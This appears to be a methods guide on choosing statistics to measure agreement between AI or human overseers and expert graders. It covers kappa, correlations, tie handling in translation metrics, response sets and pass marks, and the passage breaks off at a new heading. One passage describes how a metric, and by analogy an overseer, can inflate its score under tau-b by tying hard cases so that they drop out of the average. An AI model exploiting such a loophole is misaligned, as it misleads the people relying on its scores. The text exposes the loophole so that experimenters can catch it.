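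Experimenters comparing oversight protocols should estimate each overseer's usual strictness from unaided work and apply the same correction under every protocol. Suppose an AI critic makes an overseer half a grade more lenient by arguing persuasively that most problems are minor. If the experimenters correct the grades separately with and without the critic, that effect disappears from the results. Mixed-effects models can estimate differences between overseers and between protocols together, as long as each overseer works under more than one protocol.

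## Choosing a statistic for agreement with experts

An experimenter who wants to know how much an overseer's leniency matters needs a statistic that responds to leniency. Some popular ones ignore it, so anyone who relies on them has corrected for leniency without meaning to. In the ten-output example, where Overseer A grades generously and Overseer B swaps the 4s and 5s, either overseer can come out ahead:

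| Statistic | Overseer A | Overseer B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 2/10 | 6/10 | B |
| Agreement within one grade | 10/10 | 10/10 | tie |
| Mean absolute error | 0.8 | 0.4 | B |
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | 0.87 | A |
| Spearman correlation | 0.97 | 0.90 | A |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.75 | 0.87 | B |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 | 0.88 | B |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 0.94 | 0.87 | A |
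| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.74 | 0.88 | B |
| Ordering of the 39 pairs that the experts separate | 0.95 | 0.90 | A |
| Pairwise accuracy with credit for ties | 41/45 | 41/45 | tie |

### Errors, correlations and kappa

Exact agreement is the share of outputs on which the overseer and the experts give the same grade. It treats giving a 4 when the experts gave a 3 as just as wrong as giving a 1 when they gave a 5. An overseer who gave all ten reports a 3 would match the experts on three, which is more than A does.

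Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the two grades. A is one grade off on eight reports and B on four, so their errors are 0.8 and 0.4. Giving every report a 3 without reading it would produce an error of 1.0, so A at least does better than that on this measure. Mean absolute error doesn't show the direction of the errors, so the average signed error, which is +0.8 for A and 0 for B, is also worth reporting.

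The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of grades follow a straight line. If $x_i$ is the overseer's grade for output $i$ and $y_i$ is the experts' grade, then

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The formula subtracts each side's average and divides by each side's spread, so adding a point to every grade or compressing all the grades into half the scale doesn't change the correlation. A's correlation is below 1 only because grades can't go above 5. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of grades.

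Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the overseer's grades were shuffled among the outputs. In the example $p_e$ is 0.22 for both overseers, so B's kappa is 0.49 and A's is slightly below zero. That is a harsh verdict on someone who almost never puts two reports in the wrong order. Quadratic weighted kappa is gentler because it penalises each gap by its square:

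$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-y_i)^2}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar x-\bar y)^2}$$

The denominator is the average squared gap after shuffling, where $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the variances of the two sets of grades. The formula gives $1-0.8/3.2=0.75$ for A and $1-0.4/3.12=0.87$ for B.

A's average squared gap is 0.8, of which $0.8^2=0.64$ comes from constant leniency and 0.16 from everything else. B has no constant leniency, so its average squared gap of 0.4 comes entirely from mistakes about particular reports. Weighted kappa favors B because it counts all of A's 0.8 against B's 0.4. Correlation ignores constant leniency and in effect compares 0.16 with 0.4, so A wins.

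*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, reports several statistics. The correlations show whether an AI judge ranks answers as people do, and the mean absolute error shows when a judge ranks them well but grades far too strictly. It also reports a kappa for pass/fail decisions, since a good correlation does not guarantee agreement on which answers pass.

A correlation alone supports only claims about order. In *FACT*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared a model's scores for 36 AI-edited videos with those of three human graders and found a rank correlation of 0.62. This gives some support for using the model to compare editing methods, but it doesn't show whether people would also give 2.2 out of 5 to a video that the model scored 2.2. The 95% interval is also wide, from roughly 0.4 to 0.8, because there were only 36 videos. With only ten outputs, A's Pearson correlation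 has an interval of about 0.84 to 0.99 and B's about 0.54 to 0.97, so a real experiment of this size couldn't distinguish them.

### Intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures reliability between two graders, here the overseer and the experts. It assumes that grades are numbers with equal steps, so moving from 1 to 2 means as much as moving from 4 to 5. The absolute-agreement version counts leniency as unwanted variance, while the consistency version leaves it out. In the example, the two versions give different overseers the higher score, so "ICC = 0.9" means little unless researchers say which version they used. They should also say whether the figure describes one grader or the average of several.

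Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreement within outputs with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between grades of the same output. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two grades in the whole set. Alpha works with any number of graders and with missing grades, so it suits a panel whose members each grade only some of the outputs.

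The experimenter has to choose how to measure disagreement. With squared differences (interval alpha), A scores 0.74. If we treat the grades as unordered labels, as with categories like "finance" and "health", A scores exactly 0. Ordinal alpha uses only the order of the grades, so it doesn't assume equal steps between them as interval alpha does.

Alpha, kappa and the ICC all treat the two sides as equals, which suits a comparison between two experts better than one between an overseer and the experts who set the standard. The overseer's own scoring habits affect how much agreement is expected by chance, so an overseer who uses the whole scale is measured against a different baseline from one who gives only 3s and 4s. Mean absolute error has no such baseline, so it is easier to interpret when one side is the standard.

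### Narrow ranges and skewed grades

All of these coefficients measure the overseer's errors relative to the spread of quality in the test set. Suppose an overseer's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.7 grades. On outputs as varied as the ten reports, the correlation with the true quality would be about 0.87. On outputs from a single strong model, where the standard deviation of quality might be only 0.5 grades, it would be about 0.58. The overseer is equally accurate in both cases, with a mean absolute error of 0.56 grades. Correlations from different test sets can therefore be compared only if quality varies about equally in each set.

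Skewed grades cause a different problem, the one macro-F1 is meant to solve for rubric criteria. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the experts' median grade for fluency was 5 on 86% of 1,600 news summaries, so a judge that always answered 5 would have matched them on 86%. Gemma 3 matched them on only 13% and Qwen 3.5 on only 25%, mostly because both models graded lower. Yet both could tell better summaries from worse ones to some extent, with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30 (Kendall's tau-b, explained below), while a judge that always answered 5 could not.

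Kappa is zero for a judge who always gives the same verdict, but it also depends on how common bad outputs are. An overseer who correctly judges 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the outputs are bad, and 0.51 if only 7% are. Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which uses a much lower estimate of chance agreement than kappa when one verdict is common. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports both coefficients for repeated AI verdicts on rubric criteria, where most verdicts were "present".

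AC1 is a poor choice for testing overseers because it can favor one that never rejects anything. Suppose 93 of 100 outputs are good. One overseer rejects seven outputs, two of which are bad, and another accepts all 100. AC1 is about 0.89 for the first overseer and 0.92 for the second, even though the second catches no bad outputs.

| | Rejects seven, two correctly | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
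| Exact agreement | 90% | 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Neither overseer is very good, but the first at least catches some bad work, yet AC1 gives the second a higher score. When bad work is rare, it is better to report how much of it the overseer catches and how much good work the overseer rejects, or to use macro-F1.

Raw agreement rates are hard to compare between studies for the same reason. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which AI judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time. The judge at 96% may have had easier labels than the judge at 66%.

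The correction for chance can be large. *Reliability without Validity* found that exact agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. The best judge had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. These figures imply 69% agreement by chance, which is odd because the paper describes the verdicts as balanced between the first answer, the second answer and a tie, and an even split would give 33%. Researchers should publish the full table of verdict counts so that readers can check such figures and calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

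### Nearly right on a graded scale

Exact agreement on graded criteria can make an overseer look bad even when its grades are seldom far off. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 chatbot conversations using six criteria, four of which were graded scales, such as helpfulness and naturalness. Depending on the scale, the model gave exactly the reference grade in 38% to 58% of cases, but was at most one step away in 85% to 93%. On the single yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, it was right 87% of the time.

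Rao and Callison-Burch's results don't show that yes-or-no questions are more reliable. A yes-or-no question has fewer ways to be wrong, and they had only one such criterion, so its subject matter could explain the difference. Weighted kappa was higher for naturalness (0.72) than ordinary kappa was for factual accuracy (0.64), though the two coefficients aren't directly comparable.

Agreement within one grade is too easy to score well on to be the main result. Both overseers in the ten-output example score 100% on it, and someone who gave every report a 3 would score 70%. Its main use is to show whether low exact agreement comes from small errors or large ones.

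In the same test, Gemini resembled Overseer A in scoring leniently but ranking well. Its overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.17 too high on average, but their rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.81. The test also illustrates skew, since the model classified response length correctly in 81% of conversations but recognised only 14% of the overly long answers. A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference grades, so the results are weaker evidence about agreement with human experts than a panel's grades would be. A second annotation pass on 50 conversations did agree with the reference grades fairly well (kappa of 0.69).

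### How translation research came to count ties

Researchers who test automatic scores for translations have argued about ties for over a decade. The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest for programs that score translations, which researchers call metrics. The organisers compare each program's scores with human ones, mostly using Kendall's tau. In its basic form, tau takes every pair of outputs, subtracts the pairs in the wrong order ($D$) from those in the right order ($C$), and divides by the number of pairs:

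$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

The difficulty is what to do when the program ties two translations that people separate, or the reverse. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, list the rules that WMT used over the years. The rules matter for the ten-output example too, because A ties four pairs that the experts separate:

| WMT contests | Pairs that only the overseer ties | Overseer A | Overseer B |
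|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Left out | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 2014–2016 | Neither right nor wrong, but in the total | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | Wrong | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2021–2022 (tau-b) | Reduce the score through a square root | 0.95 | 0.79 |

B's score never changes because B ties only the pairs that the experts tie. A's score falls from perfect to no better than B's, even though no grades change.

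None of the four rules rewards a program for recognising that two translations are equally good. That mattered less when human scores were rough and ties were often accidental. By 2022, professional translators were marking errors, and many translations had none. For English to German, 53% of the pairs tied, mostly because both translations were error-free. Newer programs based on language models also produced many ties because they gave whole-number scores or counted errors.

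The choice of rule for handling ties moved some programs from near the top of the table to near the bottom. GEMBA-GPT-4, which asks GPT-4 for a quality score, came first of 18 entries under tau-b and 15th under the rule that counts its ties as wrong. MaTESe fell from 2nd to 16th. Deutsch and colleagues could raise MaTESe's score under the second rule from −0.46 to about 0.15 by breaking its ties at random, which adds no information about the translations.

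They also found a loophole in tau-b. WMT calculated a separate correlation for the translations of each source sentence and then averaged the correlations. If a program ties all the translations of a sentence, the correlation is undefined, and WMT left that sentence out. A program could therefore raise its average by giving equal scores whenever the translations were hard to tell apart. MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences, while that of a rival, Metric-X, covered 1,133. Metric-X did better than MaTESe on those 773 sentences.

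Overseers can benefit from the same loophole. Overseer A's correlation on the four best reports is undefined because A gave them all a 5. An experimenter who averages correlations over many small groups of outputs should report how many groups had undefined correlations, and for which overseers.

Deutsch and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, which counts a pair as correct if the program puts it in the right order or correctly calls it a tie:

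$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{C+\text{pairs tied by both}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

This is the last row of the opening table. Both overseers order 35 pairs correctly and recognise the experts' six ties. The formula treats A's four wrong ties and B's four reversals as equally bad, although reversals are often worse. Someone who has to pick one report from a pair that A wrongly tied can toss a coin and get the better one half the time, but following one of B's reversals always gives them the worse one. Half credit for A's ties, as in the row above, fits that use better.

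An overseer who scores outputs from 0 to 100 will almost never give exactly equal scores, so this measure puts them at a disadvantage. Tie calibration deals with this by treating any two scores closer than some threshold as a tie and choosing the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. WMT adopted accuracy with tie calibration in its 2023 contest.

Under this method, a program that ties every pair would get an accuracy of 53.4% for English to German in 2022, while the best program got 60.5%, so a program that has learned very little can still get a respectable score. Deutsch and colleagues suggest revealing this problem by calculating F1 separately for ties and for correctly ordered pairs. They also choose the threshold on the same data they use for scoring, which favors programs with finely graded scores because they have many more thresholds to choose from. A threshold from an earlier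 year worked well for English to German but not for Chinese to English, where the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%. Experimenters with enough outputs should set each overseer's threshold on a separate set with a similar share of ties.

WMT's practice of comparing translations of the same sentence is worth copying. Suppose a test set contains hospital reports that mostly deserve a 4 and staffing plans that mostly deserve a 2. An overseer who gives every report a 4 and every plan a 2 will have a high correlation with the experts over the whole set, but can't tell which of two reports is better. Calculating the correlation within each task would reveal this.

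### The limit set by a noisy reference

No statistic reaches its maximum if the experts' own grades contain random errors. For correlations, the classic formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{overseer}}\,R_{\text{reference}}}$$

where $R$ is the reliability of each side's grades. If the reference has a reliability of 0.7, even an overseer who makes no random errors and judges quality perfectly can reach only $\sqrt{0.7}\approx0.84$. That is a realistic figure, since a single model grader's ordering had a reliability of 0.72 in the audit of Brazilian essays. If the overseer's grades have a reliability of 0.8, the limit falls to $\sqrt{0.8\times0.7}\approx0.75$.

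To estimate how well the overseer tracks the quality the experts are trying to measure, the experimenter can divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reference's reliability. If that square root is 0.84, an observed correlation of 0.67 becomes $0.67/0.84\approx0.80$. It is better not to correct for the overseer's own unreliability as well, because giving different grades on different days makes an overseer worse.

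Noise in the reference shrinks all overseers' correlations by the same factor. This doesn't change their true order, but it narrows the gaps between them, which makes the order harder to detect. Noise also adds to the mean absolute error. If the error in the experts' average grades has a standard deviation of half a grade, someone who knew the true quality of every report would still have a mean absolute error of about 0.4, the same as Overseer B.

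The formula assumes that the experts' errors are unrelated to the overseer's. If both prefer confident prose, the observed correlation can be higher than the formula allows, and correcting it upwards makes the estimate worse. A corrected correlation above 1 is a sign that the reliability estimate is too low or that the errors are related.

The other way to judge a score is to compare it with the agreement between experts. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), an AI judge's average kappa with human experts was 0.65, compared with 0.70 among the experts themselves. On its own, 0.65 would look mediocre. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) makes this comparison part of a two-step test. An AI judge must first have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus. Its average kappa with individual people must then be within one standard deviation of the average kappa among those people, which was 0.80. The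 second step can catch a judge that ranks answers well but grades them too high or too low.

When an AI judge's agreement with experts is compared with the experts' agreement with one another, both should be measured against the same kind of reference. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts and an AI judge graded AI-written answers to management problems. Pairs of experts had an average correlation of only 0.158, while the judge had a correlation of 0.715 with the experts' average. The paper concludes that the judge matches the experts' collective opinion better than individual experts match one another. But the average of 16 experts' grades is far less noisy than one expert's grades. If the experts' errors were independent, their average would have a reliability of about 0.75, and a typical expert would be expected to have a correlation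 of about 0.34 with the average of such a panel. The judge's correlation is still well above 0.34, so the conclusion probably holds, but the gap is smaller than the published comparison suggests.

### When more than one grade is reasonable

Experts can give different grades because of noise, but also because the instructions allow more than one reasonable grade. An expert might think the hospital report deserves a 3 if the hospital wants to act on it, and a 4 if the hospital only wants an overview. If the instructions don't specify the purpose, both grades are reasonable, and asking more experts won't produce a single right one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy and distinguish it from ordinary disagreement, because a single person can consider several ratings correct.

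Most experiments make people pick one rating even when several could reasonably apply. Their picks depend partly on how they break ties, and an AI judge may break them differently. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask for a response set, which contains every rating that could reasonably apply. For each output, they calculate the share of people who include each rating and the share of the judge's repeated runs that include it, then add up the squared differences. The judge's error is the average of these sums over all outputs.

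Suppose 90% of experts consider a 3 reasonable for the hospital report, 70% consider a 4 reasonable, and none consider any other grade reasonable. When they have to choose one grade, most pick 3. Sara thinks both grades are reasonable and picks 4 when she has to choose. Felix thinks only a 3 is reasonable.

| | Sara | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Single grade matches the experts' most common grade | no | yes |
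| Response set | 3 or 4 | 3 |
| Squared error of the response set | $0.1^2+0.3^2=0.10$ | $0.1^2+0.7^2=0.50$ |

Sara understands the experts' view better than Felix does, but ordinary scoring counts only his answer as right. If she listed every grade to be safe, by adding 1, 2 and 5, her error would rise to 3.10.

The researchers tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks, including the factual consistency of summaries and the toxicity of online comments. They chose the best AI judge by each of the usual statistics, then measured how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property was. In the final conference version, which covers nine commercial models, judges chosen by the usual methods performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. On the toxicity task in an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small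 seventh when everyone had to choose one answer, but Mistral Small was the best with response sets.

The 31% is a worst case, and it depends on an assumption about people. The existing datasets contained only single answers from human raters, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the raters' response sets. They varied the chance that someone who gave a negative answer, such as "not toxic", would also have considered the positive one reasonable. They took the range for this chance from the AI judges, which they could ask for both single answers and response sets. For the fluency of summaries, it ranged from 10% to 53% among the judges. If people are much more decisive than the judges, the usual statistics do less damage, but they can still go wrong because of the judges' indecision.

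More single answers can't settle the question, because many different patterns of response sets would produce the same single answers. The cheapest solution is to write better instructions. A rule such as "grade the report as a basis for action" removes the hospital ambiguity, and a "maybe" option with a clear definition does the same for yes-or-no questions. If experts have already given single grades, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of answer for 100 outputs was almost as good as collecting response sets for all of them. Without any response sets, they recommend comparing the full distribution of human answers with the judge's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

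$$\sum_k h_k\log\frac{h_k}{j_k}$$

Here $h_k$ is the share of people who chose answer $k$, and $j_k$ is the share of the judge's runs that chose it. The divergence is large when the judge almost never gives an answer that many people chose. Swapping $h_k$ and $j_k$ in the formula gave worse results.

Response sets require more effort from experts. The method also works only with a fixed list of options, so it suits grades from 1 to 5 better than scores from 0 to 100. It is most useful for open questions of judgement, not for factual errors such as the wrong missed-appointment rate.

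### From purpose to statistic

| Purpose | Main statistic | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the better of two outputs on the same task | Share of expert-separated pairs in the right order, with half credit for ties | How many pairs the overseer ties |
| Recognising when two outputs are equally good | Pairwise accuracy with credit for ties | The score for tying every pair |
| Using the grade as it stands | Mean absolute error and average signed error | The error from giving every output the same grade |
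| Using the grade after correcting for leniency | Mean absolute error after a correction estimated on other outputs | The share of outputs with the top grade |
| Accepting or rejecting at a pass mark | Bad outputs accepted and good outputs rejected | How common bad outputs are |
| Replacing a human grader | Quadratic weighted kappa or absolute-agreement ICC | The same statistic between human graders |
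| Checking a panel whose members graded different outputs | Krippendorff's alpha | The measure of disagreement used |
| Judging work that allows several reasonable grades | Squared error between response sets | The instructions given to the experts |

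## Turning grades into pass or fail

Experimenters often turn grades into pass or fail before they score an overseer, because the grades inform yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a hospital acts on a report. They choose a pass mark, count everything at or above it as a pass, and report how often the overseer and the experts reach the same verdict. This agreement rate can be read like the accuracy figures from multiple-choice experiments. But it can depend heavily on the pass mark, and measuring a difference equally well usually takes more outputs than it would with the original grades.

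### Four pass marks for the same grades

In the ten-output example, moving the mark changes which overseer looks better:

| Pass mark | Reports the experts pass | Overseer A agrees | Overseer B agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or above | 9 | 9/10 | 10/10 |
| 3 or above | 7 | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| 4 or above | 4 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| 5 only | 2 | 8/10 | 6/10 |

At a pass mark of 4, B makes no mistakes and A makes three. At 5, A is ahead, although neither overseer has changed any grades. B's swaps between 4s and 5s count as full errors only when the pass mark falls between those two grades. A's 8 out of 10 at the top mark is less impressive than it looks, because rejecting all ten reports would score the same.

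If an overseer gives a 2 and the experts give a 4, their pass-or-fail verdicts differ at two pass marks, 3 and 4. The gap between two grades therefore equals the number of marks at which the verdicts differ, and the mean absolute error is the sum of the error rates at all four marks. For A this is $0.1+0.2+0.3+0.2=0.8$, and for B it is $0+0+0+0.4=0.4$. An experimenter who reports the error rate at only one pass mark leaves out the other three terms.

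The pass mark for the overseer's grades can also differ from the pass mark for the experts' grades. Suppose the hospital wants the reports that the experts would give at least a 4. If it accepts only those that A gives a 5, A agrees with the experts on all ten. A's three mistakes at a pass mark of 4 come from leniency, and the hospital could correct for that by using other reports to find the right pass mark for A.

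### When experts land on opposite sides

Suppose the quality of reports varies with a standard deviation of one grade, and each expert's score has a random error with a standard deviation of half a grade. One expert's scores then have a reliability of $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$, which most panels would be pleased with. If the pass mark is at the median and scores can take any value, the probability that two experts reach opposite verdicts on a random report is

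$$P(\text{opposite})=\frac12-\frac{\arcsin R}{\pi}$$

where $R$ is the reliability. This follows from a formula that MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, give for the correlation between two variables after splitting both at the mean. With $R=0.8$ the probability is 20%. It is 30% for a reliability of 0.6 and 14% for 0.9. Averaging four experts raises the reliability from 0.8 to 0.94, but two such panels would still disagree on 11% of reports.

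Most of the trouble comes from reports near the mark:

| Distance between true quality and the mark | Chance that two experts disagree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| a quarter of a grade | 43% |
| half a grade | 27% |
| one grade | 4% |

In this example, 38% of reports are within half a grade of the pass mark, and they account for more than three-quarters of the disagreements. An overseer who knew every report's true quality would agree with a single expert only 85% of the time.

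A stricter pass mark makes a pass less reliable, even though experts disagree less often overall. If only one report in six passes, two experts disagree on 12% of reports, because fewer reports are near the mark. But the second expert would reject 38% of the reports that the first one passed.

### The statistical price

Statisticians call this practice dichotomising and have warned against it for decades. Splitting a normally distributed outcome at the median multiplies its correlation with any other variable by about 0.80, as MacCallum and colleagues explain. Squaring that number gives the share of information that remains, $2/\pi$ or 64%, so an experiment would need about 1.57 times as many observations to detect the same small difference.

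The loss is larger when the mark is further from the median. If a share $p$ of outputs passes and $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve at the mark, the share of information kept is $\varphi^2/(p(1-p))$:

| Outputs that pass | Information kept | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 49% | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 34% | 2.9 times |
| 5% | 22% | 4.5 times |

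Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, compare splitting a variable at the median to throwing away a third of the data. They add that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. Five equal groups keep about 90% of the information, so grading from 1 to 5 loses little, and most of the loss comes from reducing those grades to pass or fail.

Splitting both the overseer's and the experts' scores is worse. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, the pass-or-fail verdicts have a correlation of only 0.59. In small samples, though, splitting can strengthen a result by chance, so a stronger result doesn't show that the split was a good idea. When MacCallum and colleagues simulated samples of 50 observations with a true correlation of 0.3, splitting one variable raised the observed correlation in 24% of them.

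Researchers seem to underestimate how much information is lost when graded outcomes are made binary. Erik van Zwet (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, describes a study of 21,435 clinical trials, about two-thirds of which had a binary outcome. The trials with binary outcomes had larger samples on average but also larger standard errors and fewer significant results. The comparison is imperfect because some outcomes, such as death, are binary to begin with and the trials may differ in other ways.

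For most oversight experiments, I think a binary decision doesn't justify turning grades into pass or fail, though that is the usual defence. A commenter on van Zwet's post argues that a running coach who must select or drop each athlete doesn't need a stopwatch that shows only "fast" or "slow". But a pass rate can show something that an average misses.

Suppose a new protocol prevents both terrible and excellent reports. Average quality stays at 3.5, but the standard deviation falls from one grade to half a grade. With a pass mark of 3, the pass rate rises from 69% to 84%. With a pass mark of 4, it falls from 31% to 16%. Comparing averages would show no difference, and either pass rate alone would be misleading.

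### How recent benchmarks chose their marks

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierScience*, tested AI models on research problems that would take a scientist at least three to five hours. An AI grader scores each answer on a 10-point rubric, and a score of at least 7 counts as success. They say they chose this threshold because the scientists who wrote the problems calibrated them so that a successful solution would earn 7 or 8 points. Building the pass mark into the rubric is better than choosing it afterwards, but they present no evidence that experts would accept answers with 7 points and reject answers with 6.5.

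At the benchmark's launch, GPT-5.2 succeeded 25% of the time. Its average score could have been anywhere from 1.75 points, if its other answers earned nothing, to about 7.4, if they all just missed. *FrontierScience* mentions average points and other thresholds as alternatives, and publishing the averages alongside the success rates would have shown where in that range the model fell.

The evaluation organisation METR has a better reason for its pass marks, because it bases them on what people aimed for or achieved on the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They convert graded results to success or failure using a different mark for each task. For one set of software tasks, the mark is the target score that human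 testers were trying to reach. For seven machine learning research tasks, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

These marks suit the purpose because human completion times are a fair measure only if the AI has to achieve about as much as the people did. But the marks treat a run that almost reached the target the same as one that achieved nothing. Kwa and colleagues used graded scores to check one of their findings, that OpenAI's o3 was above the long-run trend, and it held up. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical review of the method, reports that attempts at METR's later set of 228 tasks are also scored as success or failure.

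*ClinConsensus*, the Chinese medical benchmark, combines a mark with graded credit. An answer that meets $s$ of the 30 criteria scores

$$\frac{\max(0,\,s-9)}{21}$$

so 9 criteria earn nothing, 10 earn 5% and 15 earn 29%. The mark of 10 comes from physicians' own work. Physicians at leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group scored the answers, which met 10.19 criteria on average. However, the median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored zero.

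The pass mark also came from physicians' scoring, so it is valid only for graders about as strict as those physicians. GPT-5.1, which does the main grading, is stricter. On a shared set of answers, two groups of physicians judged 51% and 54% of criteria met, compared with 37% for GPT-5.1. If that ratio holds near the pass mark, an answer that gets 10 criteria from GPT-5.1 would get about 14 from physicians.

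The developers emphasise how far scores fall under this rule. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria but scored only 32.9%. They link this gap to answers that earn scattered points without reaching the mark, but the formula would produce such a gap anyway. If every GPT-5.2 answer had met the average of 15.6 criteria, all of them would have cleared the mark easily, yet the score would have been even lower, at 31.6%.

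The rule ranked the 11 models in the same order as the plain share of criteria met, and marks from 6 to 16 gave nearly the same order. With 2,500 cases per model, the choice of mark can matter much less than it does for Overseers A and B, but the experimenter has to check this each time.

### Standard setting in education

Exam boards have to defend their pass marks to the people who fail. They set these marks using procedures called standard setting, in which a panel works out what score just-adequate work would get.

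In the Angoff method, named after the psychometrician William Angoff, the panel imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass. For each question, the panellists estimate the chance that this candidate would get it right. Adding up the expected points gives the pass mark. Applied to the hospital rubric, it could look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Chance that a barely acceptable report meets it | Expected points |
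|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable comparison clinics | 8 | 95% | 7.6 |
| Correct missed-appointment rate | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Says that results may not hold elsewhere | 4 | 70% | 2.8 |
| States the uncertainty | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Useful next step | 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| Claims a nationwide effect | −5 | 10% | −0.5 |

The total is 18.7 out of 25, so the pass mark is 0.75, and the hospital report fails with its score of 0.44.

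In the borderline-group method, experts who haven't seen the rubric scores sort real outputs into acceptable, unacceptable and borderline. The pass mark is the median score of the borderline outputs. If five borderline outputs score 0.52, 0.57, 0.61, 0.66 and 0.70, the pass mark is 0.61. The contrasting-groups method uses only the acceptable and unacceptable outputs, and sets the pass mark at the score that best separates the two groups.

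*ClinConsensus* cites both of these methods as precedents, but its pass mark is the average score of a reference group of physicians. Nobody judged which of their answers were good enough. The average reflects what physicians typically write in that setting, which could be well above or below what a patient needs.

For AI outputs, the borderline-group method is probably the better choice. Panellists find it hard to guess how often an imaginary report would meet a criterion, and AI-written reports make this harder because they can be polished throughout and still get the central figure wrong. The borderline-group method needs enough borderline outputs, since five scores between 0.52 and 0.70 give only a rough estimate of the pass mark. If experts only give grades from 1 to 5, the experimenter can ask them whether they would act on each output. A pass mark of 4 is reasonable if they would act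 on nearly all the 4s and few of the 3s.

With either method, a panel chooses the pass mark and states its reason. The invented examples give marks of 0.75 and 0.61, but a second panel might well choose differently. Having two panels work separately gives an idea of how much the mark could vary. Some tasks also need a rule that a critical flaw fails the output whatever its grade.

### Choosing the mark and reporting the results

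The experimenter should fix the mark before seeing any overseer's results. In *Categorising continuous variables*, Altman (1991) objected to a method that derived its cut-offs from the data under study. Altman and Royston explain that choosing the cut-off with the most convincing result exaggerates the difference between groups and makes the confidence interval too narrow. If an experimenter compares two equally good overseers at all four possible marks on a five-point scale, with a 5% chance of a false positive at each, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 20%.

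The pass mark should be based on a real decision, such as a hospital's plan to act on reports graded 4 or higher, and not just on 4 being a high grade. If different users would choose different pass marks, the experimenter can use one for the main result and report the results for the others beside it, as in the table for A and B. The extra results take little space and show whether the ranking depends on the pass mark.

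The main analysis should still use the raw grades. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, makes the same distinction between decisions, which need categories, and statistical analysis, which doesn't. You can even estimate a pass rate without converting each score. *DistdichoR a R Package for the distributional dichotomisation of continuous outcomes* (Sauzet, 2018) presents software that uses the distribution of the scores to calculate the share beyond a cutoff.

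Suppose 100 corrected reports have an average score of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are roughly normal, about 34% of such reports should reach 4. The standard error of this estimate is 3.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for simply counting the passes. The method works better with finely graded scores than with five whole grades, which are too coarse for a normal curve to describe well.

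Overseers can also have a third option, "uncertain", which sends the report to an expert. Suppose the experts' pass mark is 4, and each overseer accepts reports they give a 5, refers those they give a 4 and rejects the rest. Neither A nor B then makes a mistake, but A refers three reports and B refers two. Splitting outputs into three equal groups keeps about 79% of the information, compared with 64% for two. But an overseer who refers everything never makes a mistake, so the experimenter should limit the number of referrals or penalize each referral for the expert time it uses.

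## Comparing oversight protocols on graded outcomes

To find out whether an AI critic or a debate makes overseers better, an experimenter has to compare verdicts, or finished work, from two protocols. Even in the simplest case, where verdicts are right or wrong, this often takes several hundred outputs.

### What a right-or-wrong comparison needs

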